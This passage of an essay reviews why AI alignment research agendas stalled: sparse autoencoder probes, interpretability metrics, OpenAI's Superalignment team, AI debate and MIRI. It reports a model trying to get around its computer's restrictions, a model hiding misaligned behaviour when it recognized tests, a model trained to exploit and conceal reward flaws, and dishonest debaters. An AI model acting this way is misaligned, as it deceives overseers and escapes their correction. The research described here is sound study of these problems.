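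The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. The team kept back 1,014 similar prompts for validation and drew 3,850 unfamiliar ones from other collections. The unfamiliar prompts used different jailbreaks, and some contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capital letters. The activations came from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

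Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| SAE probe with one latent | Much worse, even on the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best came close in some cases |
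| SAE probe with about 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's rebuilt activation | About 0.002 below the ordinary dense probe | 0.048 below the ordinary dense probe |

The last row shows that restricting probes to a few latents was only part of the problem. The probe in that row could use every number in the rebuilt activation, but the SAE had already lost some of the relevant information, which the dense probe found in the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, this loss raises the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from roughly one in 1,000 to one in 20.

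### Retraining on chat data

The team first suspected its own SAEs. It had trained them on activations from a chat model, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no real replies from the model. The SAEs might therefore never have learned latents that matter in conversations about harmful requests. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and, separately, trained the old ones further on it. The two approaches helped about equally, and the further training closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

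The team then tried to close the rest of the gap by starting from different SAEs, resetting some latents at random so that they could learn something new, and adding the prompts it had used to train the probes. None of this made a significant difference.

The original result was therefore partly an implementation failure, and a team that skipped the check would have blamed the theory for too much. The remaining half of the shortfall is harder to blame on a lack of chat data, though Smith and colleagues warned that their setup might have been too noisy to show the effects of the later variations. Retraining helped less by the other measure, reducing the loss on rebuilt activations by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. The new SAEs seem to have gathered harmful intent into fewer latents without recovering much of the discarded information.

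The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting latents, the team found that one of the best at separating the two training sets responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned up such differences before the final comparison, which helped the dense probe too. Without SAEs, the dense probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

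Smith and colleagues left several explanations open:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly.
- It may have missed some of them altogether.
- It may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents meaningful ones, so that a probe with few latents has no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

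The team guessed that the truth was a mixture of these explanations. The first counts against the second layer of the agenda, because a list of concepts is less useful if it omits the ones developers care about. The second and third count against the SAE or its training. If the fourth is right, the team's prediction did not follow from the theory. The team did become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, which makes the failed prediction weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears.

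The team could not tell which of these faults better SAEs might fix, writing that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". They stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs anyway. Their own result would not have been enough for that decision, but other teams had found similar problems in related tasks, and clear successes were rare.

### A wider test of SAE probes

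In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They focused on conditions where a few meaningful latents should help: little training data, very unequal numbers of yes and no examples, wrong labels, and test prompts that differed from the training prompts.

Where they could, they simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes were chosen in up to 40 tasks but brought no average gain. They also had no average advantage with wrong labels, and they often did worse than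 ordinary probes when the prompts changed.

This makes it unlikely that Google DeepMind had just picked an unlucky task. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But they had helped build the SAEs they were testing, so the negative results went against their own earlier work. A bigger limitation is that every task came with labeled examples. A researcher who has those already knows what to look for, and an SAE's main attraction is that it needs no labels.

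### Scores that random models could pass

Researchers often judge SAEs by an automated interpretability score. One language model writes a description of a latent, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. Many researchers took high scores as a sign that an SAE had found a model's concepts.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. The randomized models had learned nothing from text, yet in many settings their SAEs scored about as well on automated interpretability, especially with larger models. The score does measure something, since it fell to near chance when the same word produced different random input each time, but it probably reflects patterns in language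 that survive even in a random network. Deeper inside trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of words, while those from randomized models stayed tied to one word or a few. So the SAEs were picking up something the trained models had learned, but the usual score did not show it.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the method more separately from the hypothesis. They created artificial activations in which the superposition hypothesis was true by construction, with 3,200 features represented by 100 numbers and about 20 features active at a time. Because the features were known to exist, missing concepts could not explain a failure. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE they tested reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among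 the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

When every feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. TopK lets only a fixed number of latents be active at a time. Such a large difference suggests that changing the design can fix some failures, at least in artificial data whose features occur independently. Rare features look like the harder problem, and they may matter most for safety, since ordinary text will seldom make a model represent a plan to deceive its developers.

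A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is less damaging to SAEs than its headline suggests. They compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions and found nearly equal scores for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing facts inside a model (0.73 against 0.72). However, in the best of these versions, each decoder direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Versions with completely fixed random directions did clearly worse, scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. One of them accounted for 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the whole approach.

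In the social programs described earlier, evaluation failure meant that a study missed a real benefit. With sparse autoencoders, the scores instead made a weak method look successful, so researchers had less reason to look for what was wrong.

### Attempted repairs

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka SAE. It has several dictionaries of latents, each inside a larger one, and every dictionary must rebuild the activation on its own. The smallest may have room for "city" but not for "Paris", so its "city" latent has to respond to Paris as well. Smith and colleagues thought this had made substantial progress against feature absorption. Unlike many defenses of a failed program, the repair started from a diagnosis and predicted a specific improvement that then appeared.

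In December 2025 the same team released a large new set of SAEs, described in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The set used a version of Matryoshka training and included SAEs with extra training for chat models, which addressed two of the faults the team had found. The announcement does not report the new SAEs' results on the harmful-intent task, which would be the obvious test. Fixing absorption evidently does not fix everything, since Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered less than a tenth of the features in the artificial data with rare features.

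The new SAEs also include a penalty that prevents latents from being active on a large share of words. Such latents often seem uninterpretable, and the team had found that it could largely eliminate them with little loss in reconstruction quality. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these latents can reflect real activity in the model, such as tracking position in a text. If so, the penalty removes some of the features the SAE was supposed to find, and the assumption that a model's features are sparse is only partly true.

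Researchers may not be able to tell which repairs work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests in the standard SAE benchmark. With some settings, two of the tests gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs were trained. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the four versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each round of training. The measures agreed better when the SAEs were very different, so a large improvement would probably show up. But researchers could easily miss a real, modest improvement or publish one that was only luck. The most reliable test was one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

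### Where SAEs helped

SAEs have been most useful when researchers did not know what they were looking for. The question-mark latent is a small example, although Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can find similar faults in data. SAEs have also helped researchers discover that models sometimes plan ahead and that they represent whether they know facts about a person or place.

According to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's researchers used SAEs to examine cases in which Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, tried to get around the restrictions on the computer it was using. They found active latents that they had labeled as security risks and unsafe code. When they suppressed these latents, the model became more aggressive, apparently because they helped it recognize when an action was too risky. The labels seem to have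 been roughly right, but a developer who suppressed the latents to prevent misbehavior would have made the model less safe.

Ordinary SAEs are still awkward for this work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool but notes that a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic also trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. A Claude model used as a judge chose the new latents as the better description of the turn in 77% of comparisons. But the new latents were less useful for identifying a particular turn from a set of ten, where accuracy was 74%, compared with 95% for ordinary latents. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary.

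### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work on specific safety problems instead. The team recommends that researchers start with a task that gives clear feedback and try the simplest methods first, designing new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), but should then look for a task that tests what they think they have learned.

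The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness using the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Misaligned behavior then appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite all the research that had gone into them.

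The team also criticized how it had managed its SAE work. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It thought testing SAEs on practical tasks would have taught it much more, much sooner. This was an implementation failure in how the team chose its next experiment, so retraining an SAE could not fix it.

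Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the original goal in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers see what their code is doing instead of guessing from its output. Future AI systems may also be very different from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Researchers who understand why a method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

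Gao's evidence of progress came from a method other than SAEs. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so by training new models designed to be easy to understand, and Gao only guesses that the technique can be extended to existing ones. A failure of SAEs is therefore weak evidence against ambitious interpretability, just as the failure of a drug that never reached the brain was weak evidence against the amyloid hypothesis.

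One critic replied in the comments that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that any answer about the system could be wrong because of structure nobody had examined. The critic also saw no clear reason to call the goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if it is only a better-supported answer. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that if developers train a model against a simple detector, the model may learn to hide what the detector looks for, and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

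The two camps also disagree about how to measure progress. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. Gao prefers stricter tests of whether an explanation accounts for a model's behavior, and concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones. The experiments with random models equally support Google DeepMind's suspicion of easy intermediate scores and Gao's demand for stricter tests.

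### Results from 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) compared SAEs with a new method at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder starts as two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in English, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Like an SAE, it needs no labels for the concepts it finds.

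The test was an audit of a Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded chocolate. An AI agent had to find the root cause of such behavior. SAEs did not reliably raise the agent's success rate in any version of the test. They revealed separate habits, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Agents with the new method could find that idea even without access to the model's training data. The method brought no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, because they could find the answer there almost immediately with a simple search.

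The comparison favored the new method, which started as a copy of the audited model. That model had been trained on invented documents about the scoring flaws, while the SAE was trained on general text that did not mention them. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents. Specializing an SAE can therefore work, but the auditor needs the right data in advance. The new method also produces false claims about the text a model has processed, and it costs much more to run.

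These results support Google DeepMind's decision to move away from SAEs. They don't show that ambitious interpretability has failed, because it aims to explain how a model computes its answer, and a description in English doesn't do that. Others are still working toward that aim. *Returning to ARC*, by the executive director of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes plans to build techniques that find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and to use those explanations to detect misalignment.

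### A verdict for each layer

The first layer, the claim that developers need to look inside models, has held up. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a model's behavior in tests can mislead its developers, and that changing what happens inside the model can reveal this. None of the disappointing SAE results bears on that claim.

The evidence partly supports the second layer. Incomplete lists of concepts have helped researchers notice things they were not looking for. When researchers already know what to look for and have labeled examples, a dense probe usually works better. Nobody has had a complete and accurate list, so the value of one is untested. Such a list may not exist if models do not represent the world as neat concepts.

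The third layer is false for the SAEs built so far, if the aim is to recover most of a model's concepts. The best evidence comes from the artificial data, where most types of SAE missed more than 90% of the concepts known to be there. The information lost in the harmful-intent test also supports this conclusion. This is a narrow theory failure. SAEs remain useful for exploration, and the success of one design on the easier artificial data leaves open whether a much better SAE is possible.

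The fourth layer explains part of the disappointment. The wrong training data accounted for about half the gap in Google DeepMind's test, and the team learned this only because it retrained its SAEs before drawing a conclusion. The more damaging mistake was relying for so long on scores that did not show whether an SAE was good or bad.

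## Why did other alignment agendas stall?

Alignment agendas have stalled for different reasons. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team before the team could test its main idea. Researchers studying debate between AI systems found a flaw in their own method and later proposed a repair. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lost hope in its main research directions, but published so little about them that outsiders cannot tell what went wrong. Researchers also disagree about whether most of the field has been working on the wrong problems.

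### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team with four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI expected the method to stop working once the systems were much smarter than the people rating them.

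OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work out how to align smarter systems. The team would first have to make sure it could trust this researcher. It planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to study how training on tasks people can check affects a model's behavior on tasks they can't. It would also automate the search for bad behavior and for suspicious activity inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, gave mid-2027 as the deadline in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

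OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on the problem over those four years. About six unnamed people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to this (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*). The team could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

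How far short OpenAI fell is unclear because, one source told Kahn, the company never explained how it would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That is less than half of 5% a year, but if the company could leave most of the 20% until the fourth year, it was still on schedule when it disbanded the team.

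The refused requests are better evidence of an implementation problem, because they show that the team wanted to do work it lacked the chips for. One source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. People close to the team have an interest in blaming a chip shortage, but several gave the same account even though they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company for talking. OpenAI's budget records and the refused requests would show which experiments the team could not run.

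Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of the chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team might have done well in a calmer year if the five are right, but if the other source is right, OpenAI never gave the plan what it had promised.

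Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining 25 or so members. Goldman (2024) describes the change as folding the team into OpenAI's wider research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggests this might be sensible but thinks critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority. A list of what the reassigned researchers worked on afterward would help show whether the program had ended or moved.

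The team did test one part of its theory. In experiments published in December 2023, it trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, and with the team's best method it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that people could supervise systems smarter than themselves. But the team lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years and never built the automated researcher. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by calling for more testing of models under development, but they did not say that the team's theory was wrong.

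Implementation failure is therefore the best diagnosis, but it doesn't show that 20% of the computing power would have been enough. Like the nurses' visits to people with schizophrenia, the plan also assumed that an organization would keep paying for something expensive. Whether or not automated alignment research is a good idea, that assumption proved false at OpenAI, which was competing to release products while the team's research produced none.

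Another company may still test the idea. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has pushed hard to automate alignment research over the past year, according to *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, considers this push dangerous because a model that is better at alignment research will also be better at making AI more powerful.

### Debate between AI systems

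In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge picks. The premise is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend, because the argument for a false answer must contain a false step. The honest debater can point to that step, and the judge needs to check only that step.

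Irving and colleagues supported this with a comparison from complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems need. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check a single adviser's answer if it has a short proof (the class of problems called NP). If two perfect debaters argue, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it would take an enormous amount of time (PSPACE). This result depends on the debaters being able to find any flaw, however well hidden, which real AI systems can't do.

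Beth Barnes and Christiano then tested debate at OpenAI with people arguing about difficult physics questions. Dishonest debaters often escaped by using vague words and changing what they meant when challenged. The solution was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a harder problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the judge can check only a single division. The number is the product of two 300-digit primes. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, but finding them would take far more computing power than the debater has.

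The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which, so it has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the half it picked in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. It takes about 1,000 splits to get down to one number that the judge can check, and the honest debater loses if any guess is wrong.

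In this example the honest debater could show the judge the quick test. But on a question about economics, the debater might have only a well-founded belief that a long argument is wrong somewhere. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true answers need one. If the judge accepts any argument unless someone can identify a false step, dishonest debaters can win by making that step hard to find.

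Debate was a theory failure, and Barnes and Christiano identified the faulty assumption unusually precisely. Debate assumed that lies are easier to expose than to defend, but building a flawed argument can take much less computing power than finding the flaw. Their diagnosis is credible partly because they had been trying to make debate work. It left open the possibility that different rules would help.

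Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed such rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the false step. It instead gives each step a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

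Suppose the dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors into a million parts and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator can answer that each part has a one-in-a-million chance of containing one. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't point to a part where that estimate is clearly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

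The main condition is stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the steps must not change the conclusion. The argument about factors is not stable. If the number were prime, the correct probability for each part would be zero instead of one in a million, and an honest prover would struggle to convince a judge of such a small difference. The prover would have to find another argument, and for some questions there may be no stable one.

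The repair deserves some credit by Lakatos's test because it started from a named fault and led to a checkable mathematical claim. But a proof about idealized debaters doesn't show that the questions people care about have stable arguments, or that training would make real AI systems debate honestly.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but on other tasks, such as mathematics, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Both experiments came before the new rules. They also provide little evidence about obfuscation, because questions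 about a story leave little room for an argument whose flaw neither side can find. A good test of the repair would use questions on which dishonest debaters had won under the old rules.

Researchers may also have done too little work on debate. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to judge, and neither went very far. He considers debate the only such approach with substantial theoretical results, but has not yet seen a major insight in them. He thinks cross-examination probably comes closest.

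### MIRI's private research

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was working on the risks of advanced AI long before most of the field existed. In 2017 it began pursuing new research directions, which its director at the time, Nate Soares, described in a 2018 update. Developers often can't tell how a system built with machine learning works, so MIRI wanted to find different foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start.

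The plan assumed that such foundations existed and that a small group could find them before other developers built dangerous systems with machine learning. MIRI recruited engineers as well as theorists. It kept most of the results private because it feared they might help others build powerful AI sooner.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the effort had largely failed. Soares and MIRI's cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Outsiders have good reason to believe an admission like this, but it doesn't explain why the effort failed. The foundations may not exist, they may exist but need 30 years of work, or a group with different skills might have found them.

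To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know what the researchers tried, where each attempt stopped and whether the attempts all met the same obstacle. The attempts would count heavily against the theory if ten different approaches had failed for the same mathematical reason, but much less if most had ended because an engineer left. Without these details, the fact that capable people spent about three years on the idea and gave up is modest evidence against it.

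Ngo praises MIRI's secrecy as a rare case of researchers giving up prestige to avoid speeding up AI. But the secrecy also means that anyone who considers a similar approach today may repeat MIRI's mistakes. MIRI could reduce this risk by letting a few outside researchers read its notes in confidence and publish only their diagnosis.

### Has the field worked on the wrong problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, himself an alignment researcher, argues that most alignment researchers choose problems on which they can make progress, whether or not these are the problems that will decide humanity's survival. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

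His main explanation is that people working on easier problems are more likely to stay in the field. One imaginary newcomer works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly realizes after a few months that she has no way forward, and leaves for another job. Another works on debate, produces some small results and gets more funding. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and in each round funders renew 30% of those remaining in the first group and 70% in the second. After three rounds, about three people are still working on the hard problem and 34 on the easy one.

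A field would also crowd into the easy problem if that problem were the more important one, as Wentworth acknowledges. His model can explain why a field crowds into certain topics, but it can't show that they are the wrong topics. He assumes they are and refers readers to earlier essays, one of them by Soares.

In that essay, *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, Soares predicts that an AI system's abilities will at some point spread quickly to many new areas, while its alignment will not keep up. He calls this the "sharp left turn". A plan to train AI systems to be truthful, for example, doesn't explain how they would stay truthful through such a change. Interpretability would solve the problem only if researchers could still understand the system afterward and use that understanding to redirect it. Soares thinks most of the proposals he discusses either assume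 the problem away or try to get around it. He says Wentworth's own proposal is one that does attack it.

Soares warns that he is not giving full arguments and may have misunderstood some of the plans. The whole case also depends on the prediction that alignment won't spread along with abilities in future systems. Some researchers doubt this, and if they are right, much of the work that Wentworth dismisses may be useful.

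Wentworth also thinks that newcomers briefly notice the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn to something easier without admitting it to themselves. He blames recruitment through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics PhD, because in his experience they can see how to begin.

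One later reviewer of the essay objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in a major training program, and argued that researchers are often right to choose problems they can make progress on. Another found much of the essay insightful, but thought people can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the final problem.

Wentworth thinks the whole field failed at implementation because researchers never did the work that the problem required. Recruiting physicists would test part of this diagnosis, but only if Wentworth and his critics agreed beforehand on what counts as progress. Otherwise, Wentworth could see progress where critics see only another theory that nobody can use.

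Ngo makes a different charge, that alignment researchers did a great deal of work and much of it made AI more powerful. The community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Around 2018, debate was one of three similar proposals for supervising systems that people find hard to judge. Christiano, Irving and Leike justified work on RLHF as a first step toward such methods. Ngo writes, "To a first approximation, this next thing never came." RLHF instead helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

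Researchers disagree about how much RLHF mattered. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replied that in an OpenAI comparison, people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Barnes told him that the comparison probably exaggerates RLHF's benefit, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the kind of rater used in it.

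If Ngo's history is right, the field suffered both kinds of failure. It did not carry out the research that was supposed to follow RLHF, which is an implementation failure. Its theory also assumed that researchers inside AI companies could tell which work would help alignment more than capabilities, and this appears to have been false. Ngo thinks money, prestige and reluctance to criticize powerful people distorted their judgment. He says he joined OpenAI largely for such reasons himself, though this doesn't show what motivated anyone else.

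It is unclear what would have happened without these researchers. Other developers might have built similar chatbots a year or two later. Capabilities may also be easier to improve than alignment, in which case a more careful community might have done no better. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He argues more firmly that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

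Ngo places some of his hope in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals. He thinks it could help to align neural networks, even if nobody uses it to build an AI system from scratch. A common objection is that little has come of it so far. Its defenders reply that nobody has tried it at scale, since only MIRI and a few academics have worked on it seriously, while thousands of people have worked on improving neural networks.

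Both could be right, because a small effort would probably produce little even if the theory were correct. Suppose someone thinks agent foundations has a 50% chance of being workable. If a small effort on a workable approach had a 10% chance of a major result, finding none would lower that 50% to 47%. If a large effort had a 60% chance, finding none would lower it to 29%. But the field's small size is a weaker excuse if it stayed small because capable people looked at its problems and saw no way forward.

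The more recent record doesn't favor any ambitious approach. *Have we already lost?* (2026) lists several that researchers were pursuing in 2024, including ambitious interpretability, a mathematical approach called singular learning theory, and AI scientists designed not to pursue goals of their own. Work continues on all of them, but none has yet paid off "in a massive way". The essay still answers no to the question in its title.

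### Premises that stopped being true

An agenda can also stall because a premise that was reasonable at the start later became false. By Weiss's definition, this is a theory failure because the plan now depends on a false belief, but the people who adopted the plan may not have made a mistake.

The most common premise of this kind is that there is enough time. *Have we already lost?* points out that faster progress in AI is bad news for any plan that needed more time. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2060 could sensibly begin 20 years of mathematical work in 2015. If such systems arrive in 2028, a theory finished in 2035 will be too late to guide how people build them, even if the theory is correct and every step of the work goes well.

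Progress in AI has also weakened a reason for doing theory. Before large language models, researchers had no highly capable general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they had to study alignment in simple systems or on paper. Anthropic argued in its first paper, which Ngo quotes, that this was no longer a good excuse. Some problems may still arise only in future systems, but researchers now need to explain why they can't study a given problem in existing models.

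Another example is the "compute overhang" argument. Some alignment researchers feared that if AI algorithms improved slowly while computing power piled up, a later breakthrough could use all of it at once and cause a sudden jump in abilities. They concluded that faster progress now might be safer, because a limited supply of chips would slow later progress. Ngo thinks this reasoning was suspect from the start, because people could always assume that some other bottleneck would remain. Even those who found it convincing have less reason to rely on it now. AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so companies are spending heavily to relieve the chip shortage. Some alignment researchers also now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone.

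Reading a model's visible reasoning is a useful safety check while the model has to write out the steps that matter, but it becomes less useful as models learn to solve hard problems without writing those steps down.

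## Should a disappointing program be repaired, redesigned or ended?

A funder should repair a program if poor delivery explains its failure and someone can deliver it better at a price worth paying. If staff delivered it well and it still failed, the funder should redesign it or end it. The funder also has to consider what another attempt would cost, what success would be worth and how else it could spend the money.

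| Diagnosis | First response to consider | What to check before paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not deliver the program | Fix the delivery, or change who runs it | Can an ordinary organization deliver it at this price? |
| Staff delivered it, but the mediator did not change | Change the activity | Does the new activity change the mediator in a small test? |
| The mediator changed, but the outcome did not | Drop or revise the theory | Did the mediator change enough, and did something else block the outcome? |
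| The study was too weak to tell | Run a better study | Could any likely result change the decision? |

J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials of antipoverty programs, gives similar advice in *So, you got a null result. Now what?* It treats a null result as a reason not to expand a program unchanged in the same place, but not automatically as a reason to abandon it. If delivery was at fault, J-PAL recommends improving it and ideally evaluating the program again before expanding.

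Revising a theory can mean adding something to the program. One of J-PAL's examples is a course in business skills. Small-business owners may learn accounting, use it every week and still earn no more because they cannot borrow the money to expand. A funder could conclude that the skills are useless, or that they help only people who can get credit. J-PAL notes that such courses have looked more promising when combined with financial help.

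### Where the matching breaks down

The first row of the table applies only if delivery can be improved, and ordinary agencies may not be able to improve it, as with the nurses' visits to people with schizophrenia. In *Making Every Study Count*, Kim (2019) used case studies from literacy teaching to argue that a program's failure in a larger trial can reveal systemic barriers to delivering it. When every site meets the same barrier, the funder may have to change the activity, even though the diagnosis is implementation failure.

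Following the last row can also waste money. Suppose a program is so expensive that even an effect at the top of the confidence interval would not justify its cost. The study was too weak to measure the effect precisely, but a larger study would not change the decision.

A funder may also have good reason to support a theory that is probably false. If success would be very valuable and the other proposals are worse, even a small chance of it can justify the funding.

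### What another attempt is worth

The program from the earlier calculation has just failed on its first attempt. The probability that its theory is right is now 0.342 if nobody knows how well staff delivered it, 0.5 if they never delivered it and 0.167 if they delivered it well. A rerun costs 10 (in, say, millions of dollars) and pays 40 if the theory is right and staff deliver the rerun well. The chance that they deliver it well is 0.8.

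expected gain = 40 × 0.8 × belief in the theory − 10

- delivery unknown: 32 × 0.342 − 10 = 0.9
- never delivered: 32 × 0.5 − 10 = 6
- delivered well: 32 × 0.167 − 10 = −4.7

The rerun breaks even when the estimated probability that the theory is correct is about 0.31 (10 ÷ 32). Money already spent on the first attempt does not enter the calculation, though people who favor the program may find that hard to accept.

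The chance of good delivery (0.8) matters as much as the probability that the theory is right. If the program was never delivered but the new organization has only a 0.5 chance of delivering it well, the expected gain is zero (40 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 10). It is also zero if the chance is 0.8 but good delivery costs 16 instead of 10. In both cases a rerun is a poor use of money, even though the theory is as likely to be right as it was before the first attempt.

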